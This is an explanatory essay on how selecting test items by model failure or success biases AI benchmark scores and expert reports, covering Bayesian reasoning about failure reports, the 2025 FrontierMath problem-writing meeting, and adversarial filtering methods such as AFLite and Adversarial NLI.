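# Selection effects in adversarial and expert-written tests of AI capability

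## What a test score estimates and how choosing the questions changes it

Researchers test what an AI model can do mainly with benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a rule for marking the answers. Each question or task, together with its answer key or marking rule, is called an item. The score is almost always the share of items the model gets right, and people outside the field tend to read it like a school exam result, as a measure of how much the model knows or how well it reasons.

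Some of the best-known benchmarks consist of questions chosen because a model got them wrong, and much expert opinion about AI comes from people who were trying to make a model fail. This evidence can be entirely accurate and still give a poor estimate of the model's ability, much as a survey of hospital patients gives a poor estimate of a town's health. How poor the estimate is depends on who chose the questions and by what rule.

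### The score and the tasks it stands for

A test score is an average, so it depends on which items are included and how much each one counts. In *Adversarial Benchmark Evaluation Rectified by Controlling for Difficulty*, Mehrbakhsh, Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo write a model's expected performance as a weighted sum, Σ p(i)·R(i), where R(i) is the model's result on item i and p(i) is the probability of meeting that item. An ordinary benchmark gives each of its n items a weight of 1/n and every other task a weight of zero. Changing these weights can change the score. In one of the paper's examples, an image classifier tested on a standard set of small photographs had an accuracy of 77% on the original mix and 69% on a mix with more hard pictures, even though training on the harder mix had improved its results on the hard pictures.

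The relevant weights are those of the target distribution, the population of tasks that a claim is about, such as the questions patients type into a chatbot or the bugs that turn up in a company's code over a year. A model has a different accuracy for each population, so "how good is it?" has no answer until someone names one. Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, similarly distinguish a task from a benchmark. For example, multiple-choice reading comprehension is a task, which the Cosmos benchmark tests with one particular sample of passages and questions drawn from personal stories in English. Bowman and Dahl know of no general way to prove that such a sample measures the skill faithfully.

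*New Report* (2026), from the US standards agency NIST, splits the usual test score into two quantities. Benchmark accuracy is performance on the items in the test. Generalized accuracy is performance on the wider universe of similar questions, and it is more uncertain because a different draw of items would have given a different score. Among the 22 models analysed, some pairs differed significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. The distinction is useful, but it does not account for selection. If a benchmark contains only questions that a model got wrong, the "similar questions" are more questions of that sort, and the wider error bar is still centred on the wrong value.

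Jo and Wilson (2025), in *What Does Your Benchmark Really Measure?*, observe that the people who assemble a benchmark implicitly construct the population of questions it samples. They also found that the choice of wording is part of that sampling. On some tests of small open models, rephrasing the same questions raised or lowered estimated accuracy by as much as 15 percentage points.

Few benchmarks are random samples from their target distribution. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) describes how designers choose items for a spread of difficulty, clear wording and checkable answers, which they can do without knowing how any model performs. Here, an unselected task is one drawn by a rule that doesn't depend on whether models succeed on it. A selected test is one whose items somebody kept or wrote because of how a model performed on them. The filter model, which papers often call the adversary,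 is the model whose failures determine which items are included. Unselected tasks need not be representative. For example, a rule that picks only olympiad problems doesn't depend on model performance, but it still produces a bad sample of school mathematics.

### Failure among the chosen items

Let P(fail) be the model's failure rate over the whole pool of candidate items, and P(fail | chosen) its failure rate over the items that ended up in the test. Bayes' rule connects them:

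P(fail | chosen) = P(fail) × P(chosen | fail) / P(chosen)

The two failure rates are equal only if the last fraction is 1, which means that whether an item was chosen is independent of whether the model failed it. If failed items were more likely to be chosen, then P(fail | chosen) > P(fail), and the test understates the model's performance on the pool.

Take a pool of 1,000 questions, and suppose a model has answered all of them once and failed 100. Its accuracy on the pool is 90%. Several tests could come out of this one set of recorded answers:

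| Items in the test | Number of items | Score |
|---|---|---|
| The whole pool | 1,000 | 90% |
| A random draw | 100 | about 90%, give or take 3 points |
| All the failures and a random 100 of the successes | 200 | 50% |
| Only the failures | 100 | 0% |
| A random 100 of the successes | 100 | 100% |

The model is the same in every row. The zero applies only to the recorded attempts. Because models answer with some randomness, the model would probably get a few of the 100 questions right on a fresh run.

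A reader who sees only the score of zero doesn't know the denominator, the number of attempts or candidate items from which the reported failures came. If 100 failures came from 150 candidates, the model was right a third of the time, but if they came from 100,000, it was right 99.9% of the time. A test made of those 100 failures gives a score of zero in both cases.

Selection does not have to be this crude to do damage. The statistician Xiao-Li Meng derived an exact formula for the error of a sample average in 2018, and *Big data, big problems* (2021), a commentary on surveys of COVID-19 vaccination, sets it out:

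error = ρ × √((1 − f)/f) × σ

Here ρ is the correlation, across the population, between being in the sample and having the outcome of interest, f is the share of the population in the sample, and σ is the outcome's standard deviation. In the example above, a test of only the failures has ρ = 1, f = 0.1 and σ = 0.3, so the error is 1 × 3 × 0.3 = 0.9, the difference between the population's failure rate of 10% and the test's 100%.

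The middle term is the main concern. Suppose the target distribution holds a million tasks, the model again fails 10% of them, and a test uses 1,000 of them. A correlation of just 0.01 between failing and being chosen now adds 9.5 percentage points to the measured failure rate, raising it to nearly 20%, about double the true rate. With a random draw, the typical error would be about one point. Test makers who lean towards questions that "feel hard for AI" could easily produce a correlation of that size without noticing.

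### How failures get selected

In model-in-the-loop writing, a person drafts a question for a dataset, reads the model's answer, and changes the wording or adds a complication until the model answers wrongly. *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (Bowman, 2021) describes the usual arrangement, in which writers work against a live model, generally have an incentive to find failures, and produce a test section made up almost entirely of questions the model got wrong. The model's failure rate across all the questions tried would have to include the abandoned drafts, but often nobody counts them.

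A program can also filter an existing pool of questions. In adversarial filtering, one or more models attempt candidate questions, often written by paid crowdworkers, and the program removes those that the models answer correctly. If the test's makers publish the pool and the filter's results, a reader can work out what the filter did. Humanity's Last Exam, the expert-written test that the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI introduced in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), combines human authors with this kind of automatic check.

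In August 2020, Ernest Davis and Gary Marcus, two long-standing critics of language models, had a colleague run 157 tests of everyday reasoning on GPT-3, then OpenAI's newest language model. *Experiments testing GPT-3's ability at commonsense reasoning* reports 71 successes, 70 failures and 16 flawed answers, a success rate of 45%. Davis and Marcus acknowledge that they designed the prompts to be difficult, tried them first on AI Dungeon, a text game that ran on a version of GPT-3, and discarded those the game handled reasonably, without keeping a record of them. They call their own totals "essentially meaningless". Without a record of the discarded prompts, we can't calculate GPT-3's success rate on everything they wrote. It would be 45% if they discarded none, but 91% (914 out of 1,000) if they discarded 843 prompts that GPT-3 would also have answered well.

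Selection also happens through sharing, even without a test maker. People post an AI's absurd answers but not its sensible ones, so someone who follows AI through screenshots sees a sample with a failure rate close to 100%. Caveats also spread less widely than the results they qualify. The warning about the 157 tests is on Davis's university web page, while the subtitle of the magazine article about them, MIT Technology Review's *GPT-3, Bloviator*, read that tests show the AI "still has a poor grasp of reality".

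Successes pass through the same three gates. A user can rephrase a prompt until the model gets it right, a company can film only the demonstrations that worked, and a developer can choose which benchmarks to report. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) notes that GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and other leading models have no published score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, or on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems. The most likely reason is that the strongest models already score near the maximum on both tests, but a developer may also leave out a score for strategic reasons, and readers can't tell which reason applies from the missing score alone. The formulas above still apply, with "succeed" in place of "fail".

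### What people use failures to prove

People cite failures to support three different claims: that a failure exists, that failures are common on ordinary tasks, and that the model lacks an ability. How the questions are chosen affects some of these claims much more than others.

Selecting the questions doesn't weaken a claim that a failure exists. If the model gave a wrong answer and the marking is right, the failure happened, whether the first prompt or the ten-thousandth produced it. This can be enough, because a single counterexample refutes a promise that a system never does something. But the claim applies to a particular model, and people tend to forget which one. Bowman describes a 2017 experiment in which Jia and Liang fooled reading-comprehension systems by adding distracting text. The best system they tried scored 39 and 50 on their two altered test sets. By 2019 a newer model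 scored 69 and 77, but highly cited papers still used the 2017 result as evidence about current systems in general.

When test questions have been selected by their results, the number of failures, however large, does not show how often a model fails on ordinary tasks. Estimating that rate also requires knowing how many attempts there were, how the chance of being kept differed between failures and successes, and whether the original pool resembled ordinary tasks.

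Adversarially written tests give the least support to the claim that a model lacks an ability. Bowman argues that as long as a model makes any errors, someone can build a test out of them on which it will score zero, so a zero is compatible with nearly any level of skill. One could also build a test on which a careful human scores zero against the majority answer, because annotators often disagree for good reasons. Bowman cites a paper that nonetheless used results on one such adversarial test to state that language models "do not take into account the presence of negation in sentences".

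Even unselected failures are weak evidence that a model lacks an ability, because it may fail for reasons that have little to do with that ability. Cognitive scientists distinguish competence, the underlying capacity, from performance, its expression on a given occasion. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a child who fails a test about other people's beliefs because she does not understand how the question is worded. Similarly, a language model may be unable to answer in the required format and still give the right completion a higher probability than the wrong one. Gwern (2020), a writer who experimented heavily with GPT-3, found that another prompt or setting worked in the overwhelming majority of cases where the model seemed to fail. His rule was that sampling from a model can prove that it knows something but not that it doesn't.

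The first half of that rule is a little too strong, because a lucky guess on a multiple-choice item is no evidence of ability, though a long program that runs correctly is strong evidence. The second half does not excuse every failure. If a model keeps failing on many unselected tasks of one kind, under varied prompts and with fair instructions, it probably cannot do them.

*GPT-4 solves Gary Marcus-induced flubs* reports that GPT-4, a successor to GPT-3, correctly answered every question that a well-known blog post had collected from Marcus's critiques. The set did not include all his prompts, and they had been public long enough that GPT-4's training data might have contained some. The result doesn't settle what GPT-3 could do, but it is evidence against treating the old failures as a limit on this type of system. In *What does it mean when an AI fails?*, Marcus grants that the models have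 improved, says that he and Davis "like to break things", and thinks the real question is what it means that they can still do so. To answer that from a list of failures, readers also need some idea of how hard the two had to look for them.

### Why test makers select anyway

Test makers have good reason to look for failures, because a test that every model passes does not distinguish between them, a problem known as saturation. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) defines a benchmark as saturated when its top models are statistically indistinguishable and close to the highest score that seems achievable. The paper uses the index exp(−R²), where R is the gap between the best and fifth-best models' scores divided by the standard error of that gap. The index approaches 1 as the top scores get closer together. Nearly half of the 60 benchmarks examined showed saturation.

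The exact proportion deserves some caution because they calculate the standard error as if a test with n items had only √n items. On a test of 10,000 items where the leader scores 98% and the fifth model 96%, their index is about 0.5, which they class as "moderate" saturation. With the full item count, it would be almost zero. They used the square root so that a few enormous datasets would not dominate. Without it, the ranking of benchmarks hardly changes, but most benchmarks move to a different saturation category.

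The underlying problem is real whichever way one measures it. Telling a model with 80% accuracy from one with 81% takes a few thousand items, according to Bowman and Dahl. Going from 98% to 98.1% removes the same twentieth of the remaining errors, and they estimate that detecting it takes a hundred times as much data. (The textbook formula for two independent proportions gives a factor nearer twelve, which is still a lot of questions to write and check.)

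Dropping the easy questions makes a test much cheaper to run. If a second model fails 80 of the 1,000 questions in the pool, including 60 that the first model also fails, then both models pass 880 questions, and those don't help rank them. The models score 90% and 92% on the full pool, but 17% and 33% on the remaining 120 questions. The second model leads by 20 questions either way, but the lead is easier to see on the short test, which costs about an eighth as much. The test maker can spend the savings on more questions that help tell the models apart. This is a sensible way to rank these two models, but neither 17% nor 33% describes how often they succeed on anything except this test.

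Benchmark organisers also select whole tasks, as well as single questions, by how existing models perform on them. Bowman and Dahl recount that when the organisers of SuperGLUE, a language-understanding benchmark, invited submissions in 2019, they had to leave out the large majority of the proposed tasks because a model called BERT already matched or beat a majority vote of crowdworkers on them. Two years later, the eight tasks on which BERT had room to improve were effectively saturated too.

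Filtering can also make a test too hard. If every model scores near zero, which Akhtar and colleagues call stagnation, the test separates them no better than if every model scored near 100%.

Harder questions are the usual remedy for saturation, but there may be others. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) reports an attempt to get more information from items that models already answer correctly. The researchers had a language model compare pairs of transcripts, the full records of how two models reached their right answers, and used its verdicts to predict how the models would do on harder items. The prediction error was about a fifth of the error from using the saturated scores alone. The method is not yet dependable, because judges calibrated on models from late 2024 underestimated the first reasoning models, which arrived a few months later and worked through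 problems differently.

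## How far an expert's report of failure should change beliefs

Much of what people believe about AI models comes from individual experts rather than benchmarks. A mathematician or a lawyer spends a few hours with a model, finds a question it gets wrong, and publishes the mistake. Readers see the question and the model's answer, and have to decide how much to lower their opinion of the model.

Bayes' rule gives a way to decide. For two rival hypotheses, A and B, about the model:

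odds of A over B after the report = odds before × P(report | A) / P(report | B)

The last fraction is the likelihood ratio, which compares how probable the report is under each hypothesis. A ratio of 10 turns even odds into 10 to 1. If the report is equally likely under both hypotheses, the ratio is 1 and the odds stay the same, even if the mistake looks embarrassing.

### One failure in up to fifty questions

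Suppose an expert is willing to try up to 50 questions and stops at the first failure. The model fails either 2% or 20% of the questions this expert writes, and each attempt is independent. If the rate is 2%, the chance of finding a failure is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%. If the rate is 20%, the chance is 1 − 0.8⁵⁰, or nearly 100%. The likelihood ratio is only 1.6, so a reader who began at even odds should now give the 20% hypothesis a probability of 61%.

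Now suppose the expert adds that the first failure came on attempt 40. The probability of 39 right answers followed by a wrong one is 0.98³⁹ × 0.02, or about 0.0091, if the model's error rate is 2%, and 0.8³⁹ × 0.2, or about 0.000033, if it is 20%. This favours the 2% hypothesis by about 270 to 1. The question and the wrong answer are the same as before, but the reader should now be more than 99% confident that the model has the lower error rate.

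Each right answer multiplies the odds in favour of the 2% hypothesis by 0.98/0.80, or 1.225, and a failure divides them by 10, so about eleven right answers cancel one failure. A failure on the first attempt is decent evidence for the worse model, a first failure on attempt 12 is close to neutral, and a later first failure favours the better model.

If the expert reports only that a failure turned up, its weight depends on how long they were prepared to look:

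| Most questions the expert would try | Chance of finding a failure if the rate is 2% | Chance if the rate is 20% | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 20% | 10 |
| 5 | 10% | 67% | 7.0 |
| 10 | 18% | 89% | 4.9 |
| 50 | 64% | nearly 100% | 1.6 |
| 200 | 98% | nearly 100% | 1.02 |

An expert who will keep going until something breaks provides almost no evidence about the failure rate by announcing that something broke.

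A report that says only that an expert found a failure is still weak evidence when a model's failure rate can take more than two values, as it can for real models. Suppose a reader starts out treating every rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely. Learning that the expert found a failure within 50 tries raises the expected rate from 50% to 51%, whereas learning that the first failure came on attempt 40 lowers it from 50% to just under 5%.

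The expert's skill matters as much as the number of attempts. These failure rates are for the expert's own questions, and a good prober might write questions that are ten times as likely to fail as ordinary ones. A 20% failure rate on that person's questions would then correspond to 2% on ordinary questions, so a quick failure would be compatible with a fairly reliable model, and a long search before the first failure would be strong evidence of reliability. Forty rewordings of one question are closer to one attempt than to forty, while later attempts are harder for the model to pass if the expert has learned its weaknesses from earlier ones. Reports of failures usually omit the length of the search and the skill behind it, which provide most of the information.

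### When a single failure is strong evidence

This argument is about failure rates, but experts sometimes have a different kind of claim in mind. A single counterexample refutes the claim that a system never does something, however long the search took, because that claim implies a probability of zero. Few serious claims about language models are this absolute, though, and critics sometimes refute "it never fails" when the other side only said "it usually works".

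An expert can also see why an answer is wrong, which cannot be learned from a score. Christopher Potts, a Stanford linguist, and Samuel Bowman once disagreed in public about whether language models could handle negation. Potts (2023) recounts in *Podcast episode* that they worked out that both were right. The models did well when a negated sentence was part of a natural little story, and badly when Potts asked them to reason about it as a semanticist would. Counting errors would have averaged the two results, but the linguists could describe where the ability stopped, which helps users much more in knowing what to avoid.

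A failure that an expert predicts is stronger evidence than one found by trial and error. Suppose a theory of how the model works gives a 90% chance that it will get a particular question wrong, while the rival view gives 5%. If the expert writes down the prediction and asks the question once, and the model fails, the likelihood ratio is 18 in favor of the theory. An expert who tries 50 questions, finds one failure and then thinks of a theory to explain it has not tested the theory.

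Experts don't always have a theory good enough to make such predictions. In *AI can now do math. But can it ask good questions?*, an interview by the AI benchmarking non-profit Epoch AI, the number theorist Ken Ono describes a quick survey at a 2025 meeting of mathematicians. The organiser asked them to guess which problems had been hard for the models, and Ono says "we're not very good at that".

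### Bowman's warning about underclaiming

Bowman wrote *The Dangers of Underclaiming* because he thought researchers had become too relaxed about understating what AI systems could do. Part of the problem is that papers often study outdated models. In a random sample of ten papers analysing pretrained language models at a 2021 conference, Bowman found none that covered a model released after summer 2019 and five that studied only BERT, from 2018. The age of the models matters because BERT, given only a few examples, did slightly worse than chance on pronoun puzzles that require common sense, while its successor DeBERTa got 96%. Researchers retest each new generation of models on tasks where earlier ones succeeded but rarely on tasks where they failed, so a literature review compares the newest models' strengths with weaknesses found years earlier.

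A failure by an old model is almost as likely whether the current one is good or bad, so the likelihood ratio in Bayes' rule is close to 1. Bowman is mainly concerned with the consequences. A company that can see its system working has little reason to trust researchers who insist that the system understands nothing, and may then ignore them when they correctly warn that it is biased. People also prepare badly for powerful systems if experts keep telling them that the present ones barely work.

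Bowman proposes that anyone who reports a failure should say what kind of model failed, whether it is much weaker than the current best, and whether the test was designed to trick it or a similar model. This is a good rule, but it omits the length of the search, so a failure found on the second attempt would be described the same way as one found on the two-thousandth. Bowman came close to addressing this in the later conversation with Potts, where he said that how hard a model is to trick is a useful measure of its abilities. He particularly liked a statistic from Dynabench, a platform where people try to fool models, that reflects how many interactions it takes to produce a confirmed mistake.

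The first of Potts's two replies to the general complaint was that the public will attack any deployed system, so its makers should attack it first. Bowman agreed, and the argument seems sound. A developer fixing faults needs to know what they are, but often doesn't need to know how common they are. Bowman objected instead to publishing the resulting questions as a fixed test for other models.

Potts's second reply was that exaggerating a model's weakness may prevent harm. He says he gets emails that might as well come from people screening job applicants with a model trained on film reviews, and he feels an urge to tell them "no way", even if that understates what is possible. Bowman answered that he was writing about how researchers talk to each other, and that the case against such a project is already strong without exaggeration. I think Bowman is right about the film-review model, since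 its training data is reason enough not to use it for screening applicants. Potts's other example, a lawyer who wants ChatGPT's help with contracts, shows the risk of exaggerating. In February 2023 he called the model "a disastrously bad reasoner" for that purpose, and anyone who repeats the verdict without the date is making the mistake Bowman describes.

Bowman's own diagnosis has weak points. He attributes much of the underclaiming to a reaction against hype, but one of the papers he criticises cites a supposed limit of language models to motivate its own new training technique. Researchers who propose a solution have an ordinary reason to overstate the problem. Bowman also found most of his examples by looking for them. They show that misleading citations exist, some of them in prominent papers, but apart from the sample of ten, his evidence also lacks a denominator, because he doesn't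 report how many papers cited the same results correctly.

### The Berkeley meeting of May 2025

On 17 and 18 May 2025, about thirty mathematicians met in Berkeley, California, to write problems that AI could not solve. Their host, Epoch AI, was finishing the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a benchmark of unpublished mathematics problems, and wanted 50 problems at research level. The event's web page, *2025 FrontierMath Symposium*, asked for problems "resistant to foreseeable AI". The mathematicians tested their problems mainly against o4-mini, a reasoning model from OpenAI, which also funded the benchmark.

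The participants had good reasons to want the model to fail. According to Scientific American's *At Secret Math Meeting, Researchers Struggle to Outsmart AI*, an author would earn $7,500 for each problem that o4-mini couldn't solve. Epoch AI also promised an award for the best problem, which the judges would choose partly by how long they expected it to resist AI. Asok (2025), in *Mathematicians interact with AI, July 2025 update*, reports that everyone received travel, lodging and a $1,500 stipend whatever the model did.

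Each problem needed a definite answer that a computer could check, such as a large integer. The answer had to be nearly impossible to guess, and scripts had to be able to compute it in under an hour. The mathematicians worked in groups by field. Most had submitted problems beforehand, and they spent much of the first day watching the models attempt them and making the problems harder.

By Saturday night Ono, one of the judges, was frustrated. He told Scientific American that he had given o4-mini what experts would recognise as an open question in number theory, "a good Ph.D.-level problem". The model spent two minutes on the literature, tried a simpler version, and produced a solution that the article calls correct about ten minutes after starting. "That's what a scientist does. That's frightening", Ono said. Yang-Hui He, another participant, compared the model to "a very, very good graduate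 student". By the end of the weekend, the group had found ten problems that the model failed to solve.

The story travelled widely. A republished version, Live Science's *AI outsmarted 30 of the world's top mathematicians at secret meeting*, has the model answering "some of the world's hardest solvable problems", where Scientific American's current text has "the field's hardest". Asok, a mathematician who wrote with input from five others, including the judge Ravi Vakil, disputed much of the coverage:

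- The meeting was not secret in any dramatic sense. Epoch AI had advertised it on social media, and the non-disclosure agreement covered only information about the problems.
- The participants were a narrow group. They had an interest in AI to begin with, and the vast majority came from California.
- Some of the model's correct answers came from solving a much easier related problem, which a mathematician would mark as a fail.
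- The models had no apparent aptitude for geometric reasoning and couldn't, for example, draw and manipulate knot diagrams. In combinatorics they applied standard methods well, but got stuck on problems that took several steps and some ingenuity.
- Stories of the models' solutions passed from group to group, creating what Asok calls "a kind of echo effect".

Asok also says that participants mostly didn't think of themselves as writing research problems, because in research nobody knows beforehand whether a problem has a reachable answer. Ono's phrase "open question" doesn't fit well with this, since the contest called for problems that their writers could already solve, and a truly open one would not have qualified. Asok agrees that mathematicians were impressed, but he objects to what the press took their reaction to prove.

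In July, *FrontierMath benchmark shows AI struggling with advanced mathematics* (Wolf, 2025) reported that o4-mini had scored 6.3% on the finished tier, solving three of the 48 problems that Epoch AI keeps private. That was the best result of any model tested. Within two months, readers had seen reports that o4-mini had outsmarted thirty mathematicians and that it could hardly do advanced mathematics. Both stories came from the same project and largely from the same process, but the first described the search for hard problems, including those the model solved, and the second described the problems that remained afterwards.

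Some of those problems were faulty. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) reports that Epoch corrected twelve of the tier's 50 problems and removed another seven after a review. If an author's answer was wrong, a correct answer from o4-mini would have counted as a failure by the model. Nobody has published how many of the ten problems from the weekend this affects.

### What the mathematicians' surprise is worth

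The surprise at Berkeley is evidence, even though nobody published a count. A mathematician who spends two days writing problems and watching the model solve them has seen something like the 39 right answers in the worked example, and their surprise is based on a rough memory of those answers. It also went against their incentives, since each participant stood to gain $7,500 from a failure. If o4-mini had failed 80% of reasonable attempts, thirty people with one sound problem each would have expected about 24 failures before they revised anything, and it's hard to see why they would have found the weekend difficult.

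An expert's surprise depends on what they expected as well as what they saw. Ono told Physics Today's *Q&A* (2026) that he had arrived "very skeptical", remembering versions of ChatGPT that treated 9.11 as larger than 9.8. A model that fails half the time will amaze someone who expected it to fail 90% of the time and appall someone who expected 5%. Readers therefore need to know what an expert expected before they can use that expert's surprise as evidence, and few experts write their expectations down beforehand.

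The impression may also come partly from how the model discussed the problem, rather than from correct answers. In 2026, Ono said that the model "might not get the right answer, but it said the right things" and knew the right papers. That is an achievement, but a different one from solving the problem. Yang-Hui He warned in 2025 of "proof by intimidation", where a confident tone stops people from checking. Ono was a freelance consultant for Epoch AI at the time of the meeting and now works for, and holds shares in, a company that builds AI for mathematics. His stake doesn't make his account wrong, but a reader should give it less weight than the same account from someone without one.

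The thirty participants also don't amount to thirty independent reports. The Scientific American article quotes two of them on the model's performance, and if every group heard the same few stories, a third or fourth amazed mathematician would add little evidence. Outsiders who hear of an AI's mathematical successes face the same difficulty, because they seldom learn how many problems it tried.

We can't calculate o4-mini's failure rate without knowing how many problems the group wrote, and that number is missing. Bartosz Naskręcki, a Polish mathematician who contributed to the tier, told Research in Poland (2025) that the participants tested problems on models, refined them, and discarded many proposals. If the ten successful problems came from 30 serious candidates, o4-mini failed a third of them, and if they came from 300, it failed about 3%. The group may have discarded some proposals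 because their answers were guessable rather than because the model solved them, which makes the failure rate even harder to estimate. I think the weekend is good evidence that o4-mini was much better at problems with a checkable answer than most mathematicians then assumed, but we can't infer much from it about whether the model could write a proof.

### What an expert should record

It is most useful to record every attempt, including abandoned drafts and questions the model answered easily. Rewordings of one question should be marked so that nobody counts them as separate questions. The time spent on each attempt is also worth recording, because effort varies so much. Naskręcki's problem has a 13-page solution and draws on years of his research, but a simple count would give it the same weight as a riddle typed in thirty seconds.

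The expert should also give the model's exact version, the date, the tools it could use and how much it could write before having to answer. These settings can change a result by more than the difference between two models. *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* notes that OpenAI reported over 32% for o3-mini on FrontierMath, while Epoch AI got 11% in its own run. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* suggests that OpenAI may have used better tools, more computation or a different subset of problems. The same page records that 8 of the 48 problems in one test of Grok 4 had connection errors, which were generally scored as wrong answers. An expert using a chat window can easily make the same mistake by treating a timeout as a failure of reasoning.

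Repeating a test takes little effort and often changes the conclusion. In March 2026, Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reported that the model had solved Naskręcki's problem, which no model had solved before, in one of ten extra runs. NDTV puts the total at one success in 11 attempts and quotes Naskręcki calling the solution "very nice, clean". If the true success rate was one in eleven, someone who tried the problem three times had a 75% chance of seeing only failures. Results also vary between runs of a whole test. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* describes two runs of GPT-5 Pro that each solved six problems, with only four in common.

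Finally, the expert should write down a prediction before asking the question. The person who wrote another FrontierMath problem presumably thought it required a long original argument, but GPT-5.4 Pro appears to have found a 2011 preprint, unknown to that person, that let it skip much of the work. A prediction can also cover a whole search for failures. The Inverse Scaling Prize, a public contest that Bowman helped to run, offered awards for tasks on which larger models do worse than smaller ones. After five or six months of entries, the organisers had awarded several third prizes and no first prize. Because they had written the standards for each prize in advance, the lack of a first prize shows that many people looked for a dramatic failure of this kind and didn't find one.

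An expert's predictions of failure are useful even when they are only partly right. Suppose an expert writes 40 questions and marks the ten that the model seems most likely to get wrong. The model then fails four questions, three of them marked. Marking ten questions at random would catch at least three of the four failures only about 4% of the time, so the expert probably understands something about where this model fails. The log also records the 36 right answers, which a reader would miss if the expert reported only the failures.

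## How benchmarks are built from questions that models fail

Benchmark builders who collect model failures work much like an expert testing a model in a chat window, but they follow a fixed procedure and use thousands of questions. Unlike individual experts, they also tend to keep a log of their attempts. When they publish it, readers can see how much effort it took to find each failure.

### Filtering a pool of questions

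Adversarial filtering began as a remedy for repetitive question writing. Crowdworkers who write thousands of questions fall into habits, and a model can learn to pick the right answer from those alone. In SNLI, a dataset from 2015, a model reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. Guessing gives about 33%. *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases* (Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2020) reports that RoBERTa, a language model from 2019, still got 72% right with the first sentence hidden, when it had no way to judge how the two sentences were related.

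In 2018 Rowan Zellers and colleagues built SWAG, a test in which a model picks the most likely continuation of a described scene. To make the wrong continuations harder to spot, they had a language model write more than they needed, trained a classifier to detect them, and replaced the ones it detected easily. They then retrained the classifier and repeated the process. BERT came close to human accuracy on SWAG within months, so in 2019 the group used stronger models to build a successor, HellaSwag. In both tests the filter replaced wrong answers but kept the questions. Le Bras and colleagues point out that this method takes a lot of computation, because a model has to be retrained in every round, and that the classifier may just learn to tell machine-written text from human text.

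The builders of WinoGrande, another test from 2019, removed whole questions instead. They imitated the Winograd schema, a puzzle that depends on one pronoun. In "The trophy doesn't fit into the brown suitcase because it's too large", "it" is the trophy, but if the last word is "small", "it" is the suitcase. Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues (2019), in *WinoGrande*, had crowdworkers write 77,000 such questions in pairs, and about 53,000 survived a check by three other workers. The researchers then applied a new algorithm, AFLite:

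1. They trained RoBERTa briefly on 6,000 of the questions, threw those away, and used the model to turn each of the remaining 47,000 into a list of numbers, called an embedding.
2. They trained 64 simple linear classifiers to predict the right answer from the embedding. Each classifier learned from a different random set of 10,000 questions and then predicted the answers to the rest.
3. They gave each question a score, the share of these predictions that were correct. In the first round a question received about 50 predictions.
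4. They removed the 500 questions with the highest scores, as long as those scores were at least 0.75.
5. They repeated steps 2 to 4 on what was left, and stopped when fewer than 500 questions reached the threshold.

This left 12,282 questions, about a quarter of the 47,000. The filter uses many weak classifiers and removes a question if they can predict its answer from patterns in thousands of other questions, not just because a strong model can answer it.

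Le Bras and colleagues later worked out that AFLite approximates an ideal filter, which would check every subset of questions above a given size and choose the one on which the best classifier does worst on questions it hasn't seen. There are far too many subsets to check, so AFLite repeatedly removes the most predictable questions instead. The repetition makes the test harder. RoBERTa scored 72.1% on a version of SNLI that a single model had filtered in one pass, but 62.6% on a version of the same size that had gone through the full procedure.

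The researchers also tried AFLite on artificial data, where they knew which points contained a planted clue. AFLite removed many of those points. A linear classifier could no longer solve the remaining problem, but a more flexible one could. This is good evidence that AFLite finds shortcuts when they exist.

Shortcuts are harder to distinguish from easy questions when the questions are real. In one pair that AFLite removed from WinoGrande, William could climb only beginner walls while Jason climbed advanced ones because "he" was very weak in one version and very strong in the other. The task is to decide who "he" is. Sakaguchi and colleagues object that a model can match the negative word to the negative description. But a person who understands climbing would give the same answer, because weaker climbers are limited to easier walls. Le Bras and colleagues concede that their method may remove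 "genuinely easy examples", and human accuracy on SNLI fell from 88% to 78% after filtering.

Filtering also weakened a safeguard in WinoGrande's design. Its sentences come in pairs, so a model that always links "trophy" with "it" will get one of the two wrong, but AFLite often removed only one sentence of a pair. Sakaguchi and colleagues report that about a third of the questions were left without a partner. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (2022) puts the share at slightly more than half and adds that many of the remaining sentences are not Winograd schemas.

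### Writing questions against a live model

For *Adversarial NLI*, Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019) kept SNLI's task but had crowdworkers write the questions while testing them against a live model. A writer received a short passage and a target label, such as "definitely correct", wrote a sentence to match, and then saw the probability the model assigned to each label. The writer tried again until the model chose the wrong label, up to five times in the first round and ten in later ones. Two other people checked each apparent failure, and a third broke ties. Writers earned a bonus for failures that the checkers confirmed.

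After each round the researchers trained a stronger model, partly on the new questions, and began again. Their log shows how much work the failures took:

| Round | Model | Attempts the model seemed to fail | Attempts with a confirmed failure | Average tries per passage | Average time per confirmed failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | BERT | 29.7% | 18.3% | 3.4 | 3 min 19 s |
| 2 | RoBERTa | 16.6% | 8.1% | 6.4 | 5 min 55 s |
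| 3 | RoBERTa, more training data | 17.5% | 8.6% | 6.4 | 4 min 44 s |
| All | | 18.5% | 9.5% | 5.7 | 4 min 43 s |

In the second and third rounds, people paid extra to fool the model produced a confirmed failure in fewer than one in ten attempts, and the test sets contain only these failures. Nearly half of the apparent failures were not confirmed, which suggests that the raw count of "model errors" in such a project can be about twice the real count.

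The third round used passages from news, fiction and other sources as well as Wikipedia, which probably explains why the error rate rose slightly. On Wikipedia passages alone, the rate fell to 6.9%.

A falling error rate could mean that the models improved or that the writers lost interest. *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit* (2021) helps distinguish these explanations. Over 20 rounds of writing, people fooled an unchanging model at a fairly constant rate, but they fooled a regularly updated model less and less often. The rate therefore seems to depend on the model's quality, at least when the task and the type of writer stay the same.

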